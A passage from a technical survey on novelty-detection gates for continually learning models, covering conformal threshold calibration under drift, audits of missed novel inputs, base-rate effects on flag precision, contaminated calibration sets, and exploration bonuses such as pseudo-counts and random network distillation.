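| 4 | 0.04075 | 0.045 | pass | 0.04100 |
| 5 | 0.04100 | 0.710 | pass | 0.04125 |

At step 4 the gate passes an input it would have flagged at the original level. Each false alarm lowers the level by 0.00475 and each correct pass raises it by 0.00025, so one false alarm cancels 19 correct passes. The level stops drifting when one familiar input in 20 sets off a false alarm, which is the target rate.

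The long-run guarantee requires no assumptions about the data or the model. If the level falls below 0, the gate flags nothing, so there are no false alarms and the level can only rise. Above 1 it flags everything, so the level has to fall. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The total of all its movements is γ times the sum of (α − errₜ), and since that total can't exceed the width of the range, the average error has to approach α. After T familiar inputs, the gap between the two is at most

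(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With the values in the table, this bound is 191/T. The gap could be as large as 19 percentage points after 1,000 familiar inputs, and guaranteeing a gap below one point takes about 19,100 inputs.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices, using a forecasting model that they refitted every day to the previous 1,250 trading days. They aimed for 90% coverage and measured it over moving windows of 500 days. Of 12 shares, they highlight four for which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage for those four varied no more than it would have by chance with a constant 10% error rate. The model did keep changing in this test, but the right answer was available from market data every day, whereas a gate needs people to provide it.

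#### Right on average, wrong at every step

An adaptive level can keep the average false-alarm rate on target while the detector misses most novel images. In the earlier illustration of falling energy scores, familiar images averaged 18 after the first task and 6 after the fifth, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the operator keeps 99 calibration scores from the first version of the model and relies on the adaptive level to correct for the change. About 93% of familiar images now score below all 99, so they get the lowest possible p-value, 0.01. The level soon drops below 0.01, and the gate stops flagging images. After enough images pass unflagged, the level returns to 0.01, the gate flags the next familiar image, and the level drops again for another 19 images. The false-alarm rate is close to 5%, as guaranteed, but the gate can't flag anything about 95% of the time, so it misses about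 95% of novel images.

Gibbs and Candès intend the method for scores and calibration data that the operator keeps up to date, so rescoring is still necessary. A large step size γ lets the level adjust quickly to a change but makes it fluctuate when nothing has changed, while with a very small γ the level barely moves. In theory, the best γ grows with the square root of the speed at which the right level moves, but the operator doesn't know that speed in advance.

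Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that a method can reach its target on average without looking at the data. For example, a gate could flag everything 5% of the time and nothing otherwise. Its average false-alarm rate would match a 5% target exactly, but at any given moment the rate would be 95 points too high or 5 points too low, an average gap of 9.5 points. They propose adding up the size of the gap at every step, which they call regret, so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

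### Restarting when the error rate drifts

To keep this total low, Liang and colleagues developed DriftOCP, which holds the threshold still until there is evidence against it. It divides the stream into rounds of 3, 9, 27 and more inputs, and sets the threshold for each round from the scores in the round before. During a round, it looks back over every stretch of inputs that ends with the latest one. For a stretch of L familiar inputs it computes

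|number of false alarms − αL| / √L.

If this exceeds a limit for any stretch, DriftOCP discards the earlier calibration scores and starts again with a round of three. Checking every stretch matters because otherwise a period with too many false alarms could cancel out one with too few.

With the limit of 4 used in the experiments and a 5% target, a jump to 30% false alarms takes about 256 familiar inputs to detect. A drop to zero takes about 6,400, because the rate can fall at most five percentage points below the target. This is a serious limitation for a gate, because a detector that has stopped flagging familiar inputs may have stopped flagging novel ones too. The threshold is also imprecise just after a restart. If it is the highest of three scores, a new familiar input has a one in four chance of exceeding it. After a round of nine scores, the chance is one in ten.

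Liang and colleagues prove that, with N abrupt changes in T inputs, the regret grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no method of this kind can do substantially better in the worst case. But the proof uses a much higher limit than the experiments do. If a round begins at input 1,000, the limit in the proof is about 69, and the gate would need almost 5,300 familiar inputs to detect a change, even if it flagged every one.

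Simulations with a fixed prediction model and 10,000 inputs compared DriftOCP with adaptive conformal inference at several step sizes. The best step size differed for sudden changes, gradual changes and no change. In each case, DriftOCP did about as well as adaptive conformal inference with the best step size, without anyone having to know which case applied.

#### When the model is still training

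DriftOCP assumes that the score was trained on separate data. A second version, DriftOCP-full, handles models that learn from the same stream by breaking the rule of scoring each input before training on it. Its calibration examples are the inputs from the previous round, which the model has already trained on. To make the comparison fair, it also trains the model on the new input, paired with a possible answer, before scoring it. It repeats this for every possible answer, which takes a lot of computation. A gate that scores only the input would need one trial update per input.

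The guarantee requires independent data and a stable learner, meaning that replacing one of m training examples changes any prediction by at most a constant divided by m. Liang and colleagues show that several standard methods are stable in this sense, including some forms of stochastic optimisation with a single well-defined minimum. Neural networks generally lack such a minimum, and a network that is learning a new class can change its outputs a lot after a few examples.

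Their experiment used a linear model with ten features, which learned continuously while the input distribution changed twice in 10,000 steps. After a short initial period, coverage stayed near the 90% target, and the prediction intervals were narrower than those from a model fitted once to 100 examples. However, the relationship the model had to learn stayed the same, so the experiment shows that recalibration can keep up with a model that is improving at one task, which is easier than keeping up with one whose tasks change.

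### Making misses visible

All of these methods control false alarms. Controlling misses requires examples of novel inputs that the gate passed, and these are hard to find because nothing flags them.

In the earlier example, the camera delivers 900 familiar images and 100 bicycles. The gate flags 45 familiar images and 80 bicycles, and people label all 125. They see every false alarm but none of the 20 missed bicycles, so the miss rate appears to be zero in the labels. If the gate gets worse and catches only 20 bicycles next month, the labels will contain fewer bicycles, but the operator can't tell whether the gate is missing more of them or fewer have passed the camera.

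The remedy is to audit a random sample of the passed images. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) label every flagged input and each passed input with probability p = 0.2. They give each novel input found in an audit a weight of 1/p, because it stands for others that nobody checked. In the example, people audit about 175 of the 875 passed images and find about four bicycles. Each counts as five, so the estimated miss rate is 20/(80 + 20), or 20%, which is correct. One month's estimate is imprecise, since finding two bicycles would give 11% and finding six would give 27%. In total, people label about 300 of every 1,000 images.

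The threshold then follows the pessimistic end of the estimate. After each label, the system chooses the least sensitive threshold for which

estimated miss rate + margin ≤ α.

The margin shrinks as people identify more novel inputs. With a chosen probability, it is wide enough to hold at every threshold and at all times simultaneously, so the operator can keep checking it without weakening the guarantee. At the start, the margin is larger than α, so no threshold qualifies and people label everything. (Vishwakarma and colleagues call the miss rate the "false positive rate".)

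In simulations with a 5% limit on misses, that initial period lasted 1,770 inputs when 20% of inputs were novel and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both figures correspond to about 354 novel inputs. Coming within one percentage point of the best threshold took much longer, about 40,000 inputs on average when 20% were novel, and varied widely between runs.

These figures also depend on a margin that Vishwakarma and colleagues tuned by simulation, with a 20% chance of failure. The margin in their proof is much wider. If the system chooses among 1,000 possible thresholds, it falls to 5% only after about 16,600 novel inputs.

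On CIFAR-10, with a nearest-neighbour score, a fixed threshold that passed 95% of familiar images had a miss rate far above the 5% limit throughout. The adaptive threshold stayed within the limit and gradually passed more familiar images, but it violated the limit when the safety margin was left out.

They then changed the novel images halfway through a stream of 100,000, from digits, house numbers and textures to photographs that look more like CIFAR-10. The miss rate rose above the limit until the system had collected enough of the new images. Estimating from only a window of the most recent novel inputs sped up recovery, but a small window keeps the margin wide and the false-alarm rate high. The system can also declare a change when the estimated miss rate minus the margin exceeds α, then discard its data and return to labelling everything. In their simulations, a window of 10,000 novel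 inputs was a better compromise for this than 5,000.

The model in these tests never learned from the images that people labelled. In a gate, those images are the training data, so the operator has to remove each newly learned class from the estimate of the gate's misses and rescore the remaining inputs with the updated model. If the model learns each new class after 50 examples, the system may never have 354 novel inputs at one time for making that estimate.

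### Updating the score as well

If the score is poor, limiting misses can cause many false alarms. In the falling-energy illustration, where novel images end up scoring as slightly more familiar than the familiar ones, keeping misses to 5% would require flagging about 98% of familiar images. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, try to avoid this by also using the labels to improve the score.

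ASAT starts with an ordinary score such as energy. As people identify novel images, it trains a small network on the features of a frozen image classifier to produce a new score that passes as many familiar images and as few novel ones as possible. It retrains the network after every 100 newly identified novel images at first, and less often later. It adopts the new score only if the estimated pass rate for familiar images is clearly higher than with the old score, and it chooses the threshold by the audit method above.

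In its basic form, ASAT trains the score on all the novel images found so far and then uses the same images to estimate the miss rate. The estimate can be too low because the score has already been trained to reject those images. Yamada and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for a "calibration-safe" variant, which counts only labels collected after the current score finished training, but their experiments use the basic form.

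With the margin from the experiments and a 20% chance of failure, the safe variant would need nearly 600 fresh novel images to find a threshold for a new score. The early schedule of retraining every 100 images would never allow that many. An operator who wants the guarantee has to retrain less often and wait longer for improvements.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and a base rate of 20%, the basic form kept misses below 5% in all four tests with unchanging novel images. When it started from the energy score, by the end it passed more than 40% more familiar images than the method that adjusted only the threshold. But it took longer to start passing any, because its margin is wider.

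When the novel images changed from places to CIFAR-100 objects, ASAT at first missed more of the objects than the fixed score did, because it had specialised in recognising places. It then recovered and again passed more of the familiar images than the fixed score did. The detector learned, but the classifier underneath stayed frozen and the set of familiar classes didn't grow, so these results don't cover a detector on a model that keeps learning.

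### What each method needs

| Method | Error it controls | Labels | Main assumption | What the operator stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling conformal prediction | False alarms, at most 2α | A random sample of familiar inputs | Exchangeable familiar inputs | Past inputs' scores and the model versions that produced them |
| Adaptive conformal inference | False alarms, averaged over a long period | A verdict on each decision used for updating | None for the average | The working level and up-to-date calibration scores |
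| DriftOCP | False alarms, with a small total gap over time | As above | Independent inputs and a separately trained score | Scores from the current and previous rounds |
| DriftOCP-full | As above | As above | Independent inputs and a stable learner | The training data |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | Misses, at most α with a chosen probability | All flagged inputs and a random share of passed ones | A fixed score and unchanging novel inputs | Labelled novel inputs and their weights |
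| ASAT, calibration-safe variant | As above | As above | Unchanging novel inputs | As above, plus familiar examples for training the score |

Both kinds of method need some of the same labels, so one audit can serve both. The operator selects 20% of inputs at random before the gate scores them, and people label these along with everything the gate flags. In the camera example, this still takes about 300 labels per 1,000 images. The random sample contains about 180 familiar images, which the operator can use to track false alarms by any of the first four methods. It also contains about four of the missed bicycles, which the operator needs to estimate misses.

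However, if the scores of familiar and novel inputs overlap too much, no threshold can keep both error rates within their limits, and the operator has to decide which limit to relax.

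## What happens when novel inputs become rarer or commoner?

When novel inputs become rarer, most of a detector's flags can become wrong even if both of its error rates stay on target. In the camera example, 100 of 1,000 images show bicycles. The detector catches 80 of them and also flags 45 familiar images, so 64% of its flags are right. If only 10 images in 1,000 show bicycles, the same detector catches 8 and flags about 50 familiar images, so 14% of its flags are right. With one bicycle in 1,000 images, 1.6% of its flags are right.

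Bayes' rule gives the general formula. For a base rate π, a detection rate d (the share of novel inputs that the detector catches) and a false-alarm rate f,

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

A flag multiplies the odds that an input is novel by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, d/f, which is 16 here. At a base rate of 10%, odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, so 64% of flags are right. At a base rate of 1%, odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, so only about 14% are right. Raising d from 0.8 to its maximum of 1 would help little, so the false-alarm rate has to fall. To keep 64% of flags right at a base rate of 1%, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of 0.45% while still catching 80% of novel inputs. A conformal threshold that strict needs at least 219 calibration examples, and with the same scores it would catch fewer novel inputs than before.

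*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes two real detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of one detector's flags are right but only 13% of the other's, mainly because the second has 9.4 times as many false alarms. The formula implies that with equal numbers of real and generated images, the figures would be 99% and 94%, so the detectors would look almost equally good.

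### Learning lowers the base rate and bursts raise it

Once the model learns a class, that class is no longer novel. Suppose bicycles make up 6% of the camera's images, scooters 3% and all other unfamiliar things 1%. After the model learns bicycles, the base rate of novel images falls from 10% to 4%, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 64% to 40%. After it learns scooters too, the base rate is 1% and the share is 14%. The gate is likely to find the most common novel classes first, so if the model learns them successfully, only rare ones will soon be left.

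Novel inputs can also arrive in bursts. On the day of a cycle race, bicycles might appear in 60% of images. The detector would flag 500 of every 1,000 images, and 96% of the flags would be right. But it would also pass 120 images of bicycles, or 24% of the passed images instead of the usual 2%. An operator who treats passed images as familiar would get a badly contaminated calibration set that day.

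If d and f stay constant, the operator can estimate the base rate as (r − f)/(d − f), where r is the flag rate, the share of inputs flagged. A flag rate of 12.5% gives (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 10%. However, the flag rate would also be 12.5% if no inputs were novel and a change in the weather had raised the false-alarm rate to 12.5%.

### What benchmarks assume about the base rate

Most published figures don't account for the base rate of novel inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that AUROC and FPR95 depend only on a score's ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. Neither rate depends on what proportion of the test inputs are novel.

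Average precision, which averages the share of correct flags over many thresholds, depends on how common novel inputs are. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, warns that this measure looks better when novel images are plentiful, while models in clinics mostly receive familiar ones. To address this, *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) reports average precision separately for each base rate of novel inputs.

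In class-incremental benchmarks, the base rate of novel inputs depends on the test design. In the ten-task benchmark of Gupta and colleagues, classes the model hasn't yet been taught make up 90% of test images after the first task and 10% after the ninth. If a detector always flagged 80% of novel images and 5% of familiar ones, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 99% to 64% between those two points.

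In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead keep the ratio of novel to familiar test images the same at every stage. This makes stages easier to compare, because a change in average precision must come from the model or the detector. For CIFAR-100, the full test combines 10,000 familiar images with one of several novel sets, including 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, 10,000 handwritten digits, 5,640 textures and 33,773 photographs of places. The base rate of novel images therefore ranges from 36% to 77%, depending on the set. Gupta and colleagues object that even equal numbers of novel and familiar images overstate how common novel inputs are in real use.

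The difference matters more for these models than for the camera, because their detectors are weaker. Miao and colleagues found that iCaRL with the energy score missed an average of 83.7% of novel images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, 76% of flags would be correct if half the images were novel, but only 3% if 1% were novel.

### Three rules for deciding how much to flag

An operator can hold the false-alarm rate fixed, flag a fixed fraction of inputs, or cap the expected share of flags that are wrong. The table compares these rules, assuming that scores for familiar and novel inputs are normally distributed with equal spreads, and that their means are far enough apart for the detector to catch 80% of novel inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. It also assumes large batches and a large calibration set. The fixed fraction is 12.5%, the share that the first rule flags when 10% of inputs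 are novel, and the cap on wrong flags is 20%.

| Rule | Base rate | Flags per 1,000 inputs | Flags that are right | Novel inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 1% | 58 | 14% | 80% |
| 5% false alarms | 10% | 125 | 64% | 80% |
| 5% false alarms | 50% | 425 | 94% | 80% |
| Flag 12.5% of inputs | 1% | 125 | 7% | 90% |
| Flag 12.5% of inputs | 10% | 125 | 64% | 80% |
| Flag 12.5% of inputs | 50% | 125 | almost all | 25% |
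| At most 20% wrong | 1% | 3 | 80% | 22% |
| At most 20% wrong | 10% | 76 | 82% | 63% |
| At most 20% wrong | 50% | 491 | 90% | 88% |

Flagging a fixed fraction of inputs makes the labelling work predictable, but it wastes most of that work when novel inputs are rare and misses most of them when they arrive in a burst. A cap on wrong flags adjusts the threshold more usefully, making it stricter when novel inputs are rare and more lenient when they are common.

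The better rule for a gate depends on what happens to flagged inputs. If people label each one before the model trains on it, a wrong flag wastes only one label, and a fixed false-alarm rate has the advantage of still catching rare classes. If the model trains on flagged inputs without a check, it learns errors from wrong flags, so the cap is safer. But the cap also slows learning. When 1% of inputs are novel, a gate that catches 22% of them takes almost four times as long to collect the same number of examples as one that catches 80%.

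### Capping the share of wrong flags

The usual way to enforce the cap is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on a batch of m inputs:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each input and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, where q is the cap.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a batch has ten inputs, the cap is 20%, and the five smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.011, 0.065, 0.070 and 0.150. The limits for the first five positions are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The fourth p-value is within its limit and no later one is, so the procedure flags the four inputs with the smallest p-values. These include the third, even though its p-value of 0.065 is above its limit of 0.06.

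A familiar input has at most a chance t of getting a p-value of t or less. At a threshold of 0.08, the ten inputs should therefore produce at most 0.8 wrong flags on average, which is 20% of the four flags. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as choosing the largest t for which mt divided by the number of flags is at most the cap, where m is the number of inputs. When more inputs are novel, more p-values are small, so the rule allows a higher t.

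All the p-values in a batch use the same calibration set, so they aren't independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unfamiliar. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's guarantee still holds, because the p-values tend to rise and fall together and the procedure works under this positive dependence.

The cap applies to the average batch, though, and a gate pools the flags from many batches. In a batch with no novel inputs, any flag is wrong. With a 20% cap, up to one such batch in five will contain a flag. After a long period without novelty, the flagged inputs could therefore all be familiar even though the procedure has stayed within its cap.

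Rare novelty also calls for a larger calibration set, which allows smaller p-values. Marandon and colleagues advise having more than m/(qM) calibration examples, where m is the number of inputs, q is the cap, and M is the number of flags the operator can confidently expect. For 1,000 inputs and a 20% cap, this means more than 100 examples if the operator expects at least 50 flags, and more than 5,000 if the operator can count on only one.

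#### Learning the score from the batch

The same work introduces AdaDetect, which also uses the unlabelled batch to improve the score:

1. Split the known familiar examples into two parts.
2. Train a classifier to tell the first part from a mixture of the second part and the new batch. Its output is the unfamiliarity score.
3. Compute p-values for the new batch by comparing its scores with those of the second part.
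4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Novel inputs occur only in the mixture, so recognising them helps the classifier. The classifier trains on the second part and the new batch in the same way, with no information about which inputs came from which, so their familiar members remain exchangeable. The cap therefore holds however good or bad the classifier is, even though calibration examples must normally stay out of training.

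The expected share of wrong flags is at most q times the familiar share of the batch. If half the inputs are novel, a 20% cap keeps the expected share of wrong flags to at most 10%. To use the rest of the 20%, a variant of AdaDetect estimates the familiar share with Storey's method. Familiar p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while novel ones are mostly small, so nearly all the p-values above 0.5 should belong to familiar inputs. If 250 of 1,000 p-values are above 0.5, about 500 inputs are probably familiar, and the variant runs the procedure with a cap of about 40% instead of 20%.

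AdaDetect has less to learn from when novelty is rare. If 1% of 1,000 new inputs are novel, mixing them with the 1,000 familiar examples in the second part gives only 10 novel inputs out of 2,000. AdaDetect also depends on the familiar inputs staying the same. If it has started to snow since the operator collected the familiar examples, the classifier can use snow to separate the new inputs from those examples, and AdaDetect will flag snowy cars as novel.

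### Recalibrating on an unlabelled stream

When familiar inputs change, the operator needs recent examples of them. The easiest to collect are the camera's latest images, but some of those are novel. Suppose the operator wants a 5% false-alarm rate and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of recent scores. This flags 5% of all inputs. With the scores assumed in the table and a base rate of 10%, most of the flagged inputs are novel, so the false-alarm rate is only 0.5%. The detector catches 46% of novel inputs instead of the 80% it would catch at a 5% false-alarm rate.

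*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that novel inputs in the calibration set push the false-alarm rate below its target whenever they generally score above the familiar ones. For example, take a calibration set with 950 familiar and 50 novel inputs and a 5% target. About 50 inputs score above the threshold. If 40 of these are novel, only 10 are familiar, so the false-alarm rate is about 1% (10 of 950). If the novel inputs score unusually low instead, they lower the threshold and cause extra false alarms. In tests on nine datasets, contamination consistently made the detector too cautious about flagging inputs.

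Removing the highest scores from the calibration set can remove unusual familiar inputs as well as novel ones. If the set was clean, removing the top 5% and taking the 95th percentile of the rest gives almost 10% false alarms. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, finds that trimming helps when it removes novel inputs much more often than familiar ones and doesn't change the spread of the familiar scores. Trimming by the detector's own score fails the second condition. Bashari and colleagues instead have people check a small number of calibration inputs, say the 50 highest-scoring, and the operator removes only those confirmed as novel.

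### Correcting the quantile instead of the sample

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, corrects for contamination without labels. The paper also gives a theory of how detectors contaminate their own reference sets, which the next section covers. The experiments covered 96 test settings, which combined images, text and documents with several pretrained encoders, and used nearest-neighbour distance as the score.

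A threshold set once on training data gave 19.4% false alarms on average, against a target of 10%. Balachandran attributes the excess to a change in the variance of the features between training and test data. At least part of it may come from the problem described earlier, that a system scores the examples it was fitted to as more familiar than new ones. Recentring the features didn't help. Correcting both their mean and variance closed about 75% of the gap when the correct values were known, but only 38% when the system estimated them from the stream.

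Balachandran's method, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), takes a quantile of the whole stream and adjusts the level, without trying to work out which inputs are familiar. In an invented example, the target is 10% and the window holds 4,000 recent inputs, of which 200 are novel. The familiar inputs have drifted, so only 46% of their p-values against the old calibration set are above 0.5. None of the novel inputs' p-values are above 0.5.

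1. **Estimate the novel share.** There are 0.46 × 3,800 = 1,748 p-values above 0.5. If every input were familiar and nothing had changed, there would be about 2,000. The Storey estimate of the novel share is 1 − 1,748/2,000, or 12.6%.
2. **Allow for chance in the estimate.** For 95% confidence overall, the margin with 4,000 inputs is 4.3 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 16.9%.
3. **Correct the quantile.** Flag at most 10% × (1 − 0.169) = 8.3% of the stream.
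4. **Allow for chance in the quantile.** Subtract another 2.2 points, which leaves 6.1%. The threshold goes just below the 245 highest scores in the window.
5. **Apply the threshold to the next batch**, then update the window and repeat.

The correction works because it allows for the worst case, in which every flagged input is familiar. Even then, the false-alarm rate in this window would be 245/3,800, or 6.4%. In practice, many flagged inputs will be novel, so the rate will be lower.

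#### What CDC assumes

The estimate of 12.6% is too high because drift lowered the p-values of familiar inputs, which looks like extra novelty. This error is on the safe side, but the estimate can also be too low if many novel inputs have p-values above 0.5, or if familiar inputs now look more familiar than the old calibration set. Balachandran's guarantee therefore requires that drift lower the number of p-values above 0.5 by at least as much as novel inputs raise it, a condition nobody can check without labels.

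When novelty is rare, underestimating its share of inputs does little harm. If CDC estimated the novel share as zero when it was 5%, the limit on false alarms would rise only from 10% to 10%/0.95, or 10.5%. If the true share were 50%, an estimate of zero would double the limit to 20%.

An operator can avoid the condition by replacing the estimate with a fixed upper limit on the base rate, such as 20%. The guarantee then holds for any novel inputs as long as the base rate stays below the limit. This version doesn't use the old calibration set, so after a model update the operator would only have to rescore the recent window with the new model. However, Balachandran didn't test CDC on a model that was still learning.

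The guarantee also assumes that the inputs in the window are independent draws from one mixture, which bursts violate. Balachandran proves a version for inputs that arrive in blocks. But with 4,000 inputs and blocks of up to 100, the margin in step 4 grows to about 40 percentage points and the detector can't flag anything. Small windows cause the same problem. With 500 independent inputs, the margin is 6.3 points, more than the whole allowance for a 5% target.

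#### Results

Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs in which the old threshold gave at least 12% false alarms and the base rate was at most 10%. CDC averaged 4.2% false alarms and never exceeded 7.5%. In the runs with bursts, it averaged 4.1% false alarms without the larger margin.

The median detection rate was 67% of the rate achieved by a threshold set with labelled familiar test data. This figure ranged from 59% for text to 78% for large pretrained image encoders. Leaving out the margin in step 2 raised the overall figure to 71%, so most of the loss had other causes. CDC raised less than half of the false alarms it was allowed, which suggests that its worst-case assumption about flagged inputs substantially lowers the detection rate.

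### Why some detection is lost without labels

Better statistics can't remove all of this loss. Balachandran proves this by describing two situations that produce identical streams of scores. The example here has 1,000 inputs and a 10% target, and "the tail" means the range that held the top 10% of familiar scores at calibration.

- **Drift:** all 1,000 inputs are familiar, but they have changed, and 145 of them now score in the tail.
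- **Contamination:** 950 inputs are familiar and haven't changed, so 95 of them score in the tail. The other 50 are novel and have scores spread exactly like those of familiar inputs in the tail. This also puts 145 inputs there.

A rule without labels receives the same scores in both cases, so it must set the same threshold. To keep the false-alarm rate within 10% under drift, it can flag at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs, the top 100 of the 145 in the tail. Under contamination, novel and familiar inputs are evenly mixed in the tail, so those 100 flags catch only 100/145, or 69%, of the novel inputs. Someone with labels would know that nothing had drifted and could flag the whole tail, catching all 50 novel inputs with 95 false alarms among the 950 familiar inputs, exactly 10%.

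In general, a label-free rule that keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α under drift can guarantee a detection rate of at most

α / (π + α(1 − π)).

| Base rate | Ceiling with a 10% target | Ceiling with a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 84% |
| 5% | 69% | 51% |
| 10% | 53% | 34% |
| 50% | 18% | 10% |

The ceiling is lowest during bursts of novel inputs, when there is most to learn. A gate that has already learned the common classes and receives few novel inputs loses much less.

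These figures are for the worst case, in which novel inputs score just like unusual familiar ones. Most novel inputs are easier to recognise. At base rates of 5% and 10%, CDC's medians were 75% and 54% of the best attainable detection, above the ceilings of 69% and 53%, so the test data were evidently easier than the worst case. CDC's median of 67% therefore doesn't show that it is nearly optimal, even though it is close to the 69% ceiling.

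The theorem concerns changes in the world, not model updates, whose effect the operator can measure by rescoring archived inputs.

An operator can settle the question by assuming that familiar inputs haven't changed, then keep the old threshold and flag all 145 inputs in the tail. But if the cause was drift, the false-alarm rate will be 14.5%. Looking at more than the scores may also help, since 50 bicycles resemble one another and might form a cluster, though drifted familiar inputs, such as a new model of car, could easily form one too.

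Labeling a few inputs distinguishes drift from contamination more reliably. If people check ten random inputs from the tail, all ten will be familiar under drift. Under contamination, about a third of the tail is novel, and the chance of finding no novel input among the ten is about 1%. Real streams can contain both drift and novel inputs, so the operator also has to estimate how much of the tail is novel. An estimate within ten percentage points takes about 90 labels, and the random audits described earlier can supply some of them.

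## What goes wrong when a model judges its own unfamiliarity?

Two kinds of feedback can make a gate go wrong. In the score loop, the unfamiliarity score comes from the model that the gate is training, so every training step also changes the score. In the reference loop, the detector's past decisions determine which examples it compares new inputs with, so one wrong decision can lead to more. A detector can have either loop without the other. For example, a detector that uses only the model's softmax confidence has the score loop but keeps no reference set. If a detector is built on a frozen network, its features stay fixed, but its mistakes can still accumulate in its reference set.

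### Training makes an input look familiar, right or wrong

Suppose an annotator mislabels a bicycle as a pedestrian, and the model trains on it. Training on the correct label might have produced logits of 0 for car, 0 for pedestrian and 9 for bicycle on this image. Training on the wrong label produces 9 for pedestrian and 0 for the other two. Confidence is 0.9998 and energy is −9.0 in both cases, so neither score distinguishes a learned bicycle from a mislearned one. The gate will probably pass the next bicycle, and nobody will get the chance to correct the label. A model that trains on its own predictions for passed images can develop the same problem without an annotator's error.

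Forgetting has the opposite effect. As the TinyImageNet experiment showed, images that the model once knew can score much like novel ones.

### Should novelty depend on the learner?

There is a good argument that the score should change as the model learns, because the gate is meant to find what the model hasn't learned yet. If so, the score loop is not a fault.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make a similar argument about safety monitors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and they want monitors to reject all other inputs. In one example, they brightened familiar photographs in steps, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The photographs don't obviously stop being familiar at any one step, but it is always clear whether the model classified a given photograph correctly.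 Models with different weights usually have different scopes, so a detector that tracks a model's scope has to change whenever the model learns.

Researchers studying exploration have long used novelty signals that are meant to fade with learning. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards, but in some video games rewards are so rare that random play almost never finds one. Researchers therefore add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

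#### Pseudo-counts

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has seen a situation, but in a large game hardly any screen appears twice. To get around this, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, work out a count from how much a model learns. A density model gives each screen a probability, P before training on that screen and P′ immediately afterwards. If the model were simply counting, P would be N/n and P′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of times it had seen the screen and n the number of screens in total. Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

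N = P(1 − P′) / (P′ − P).

If one sighting raises the probability from 0.0100 to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is about 1. If it raises the probability from 0.2000 to 0.2079, the pseudo-count is about 20. The bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the pseudo-count. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most earlier agents scored close to zero, an agent with this bonus learned to reach 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

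The method needs a density model whose probability for a screen never falls after training on that screen, since the pseudo-count would then be negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the density model must also learn more and more slowly, which is awkward for a model that never stops learning. Suppose the density model moves a fixed 1% of the way towards each new input. The formula then reduces to N = 99P, where N is the pseudo-count and P is the probability the model gives the input. If bicycles make up 10% of the stream, their pseudo-count levels off at about 10, even after a million bicycles. If bicycles then stop appearing, it halves every 69 inputs. With a constant learning rate, the pseudo-count therefore measures how recently and how often the model has seen something, not the total number of times. That may suit a learner that forgets.

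#### Random network distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replace the density model with two networks. They leave the first at its random initial weights and train the second to predict the first's outputs on everything the agent encounters. The second network's prediction error is the novelty score. To test this, they trained the predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the lower the predictor's error on new images of that digit.

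Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- the predictor has trained on few similar examples
- the thing it predicts is random
- the predictor lacks information or can't represent the answer
- training hasn't found the best solution.

A model's prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a lack of similar examples. Error can also come from randomness. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next screen can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. Random network distillation avoids this by having the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network. That output is always the same for the same input, and the predictor can be built to represent it. The error can still stay high on familiar inputs if training fails to fit the predictor to the target. With this bonus,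 the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level of the game Montezuma's Revenge.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the score a clearer meaning by proving that, for infinitely wide networks trained until they stop changing, the expected error equals the variance among an ensemble's predictions. Neither condition holds for a predictor attached to a continual learner, which has finite width and never stops changing. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) objects that how fast the bonus fades is not clearly defined, because it depends on how the network happens to train. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) considers it a serious drawback that the signal eventually disappears as the predictor generalises. A predictor can also lose its ability to learn, in which case familiar inputs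 would keep scoring as new. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) adds regularisation to prevent this and finds that it matters for reliable exploration.

#### Exposure isn't learning

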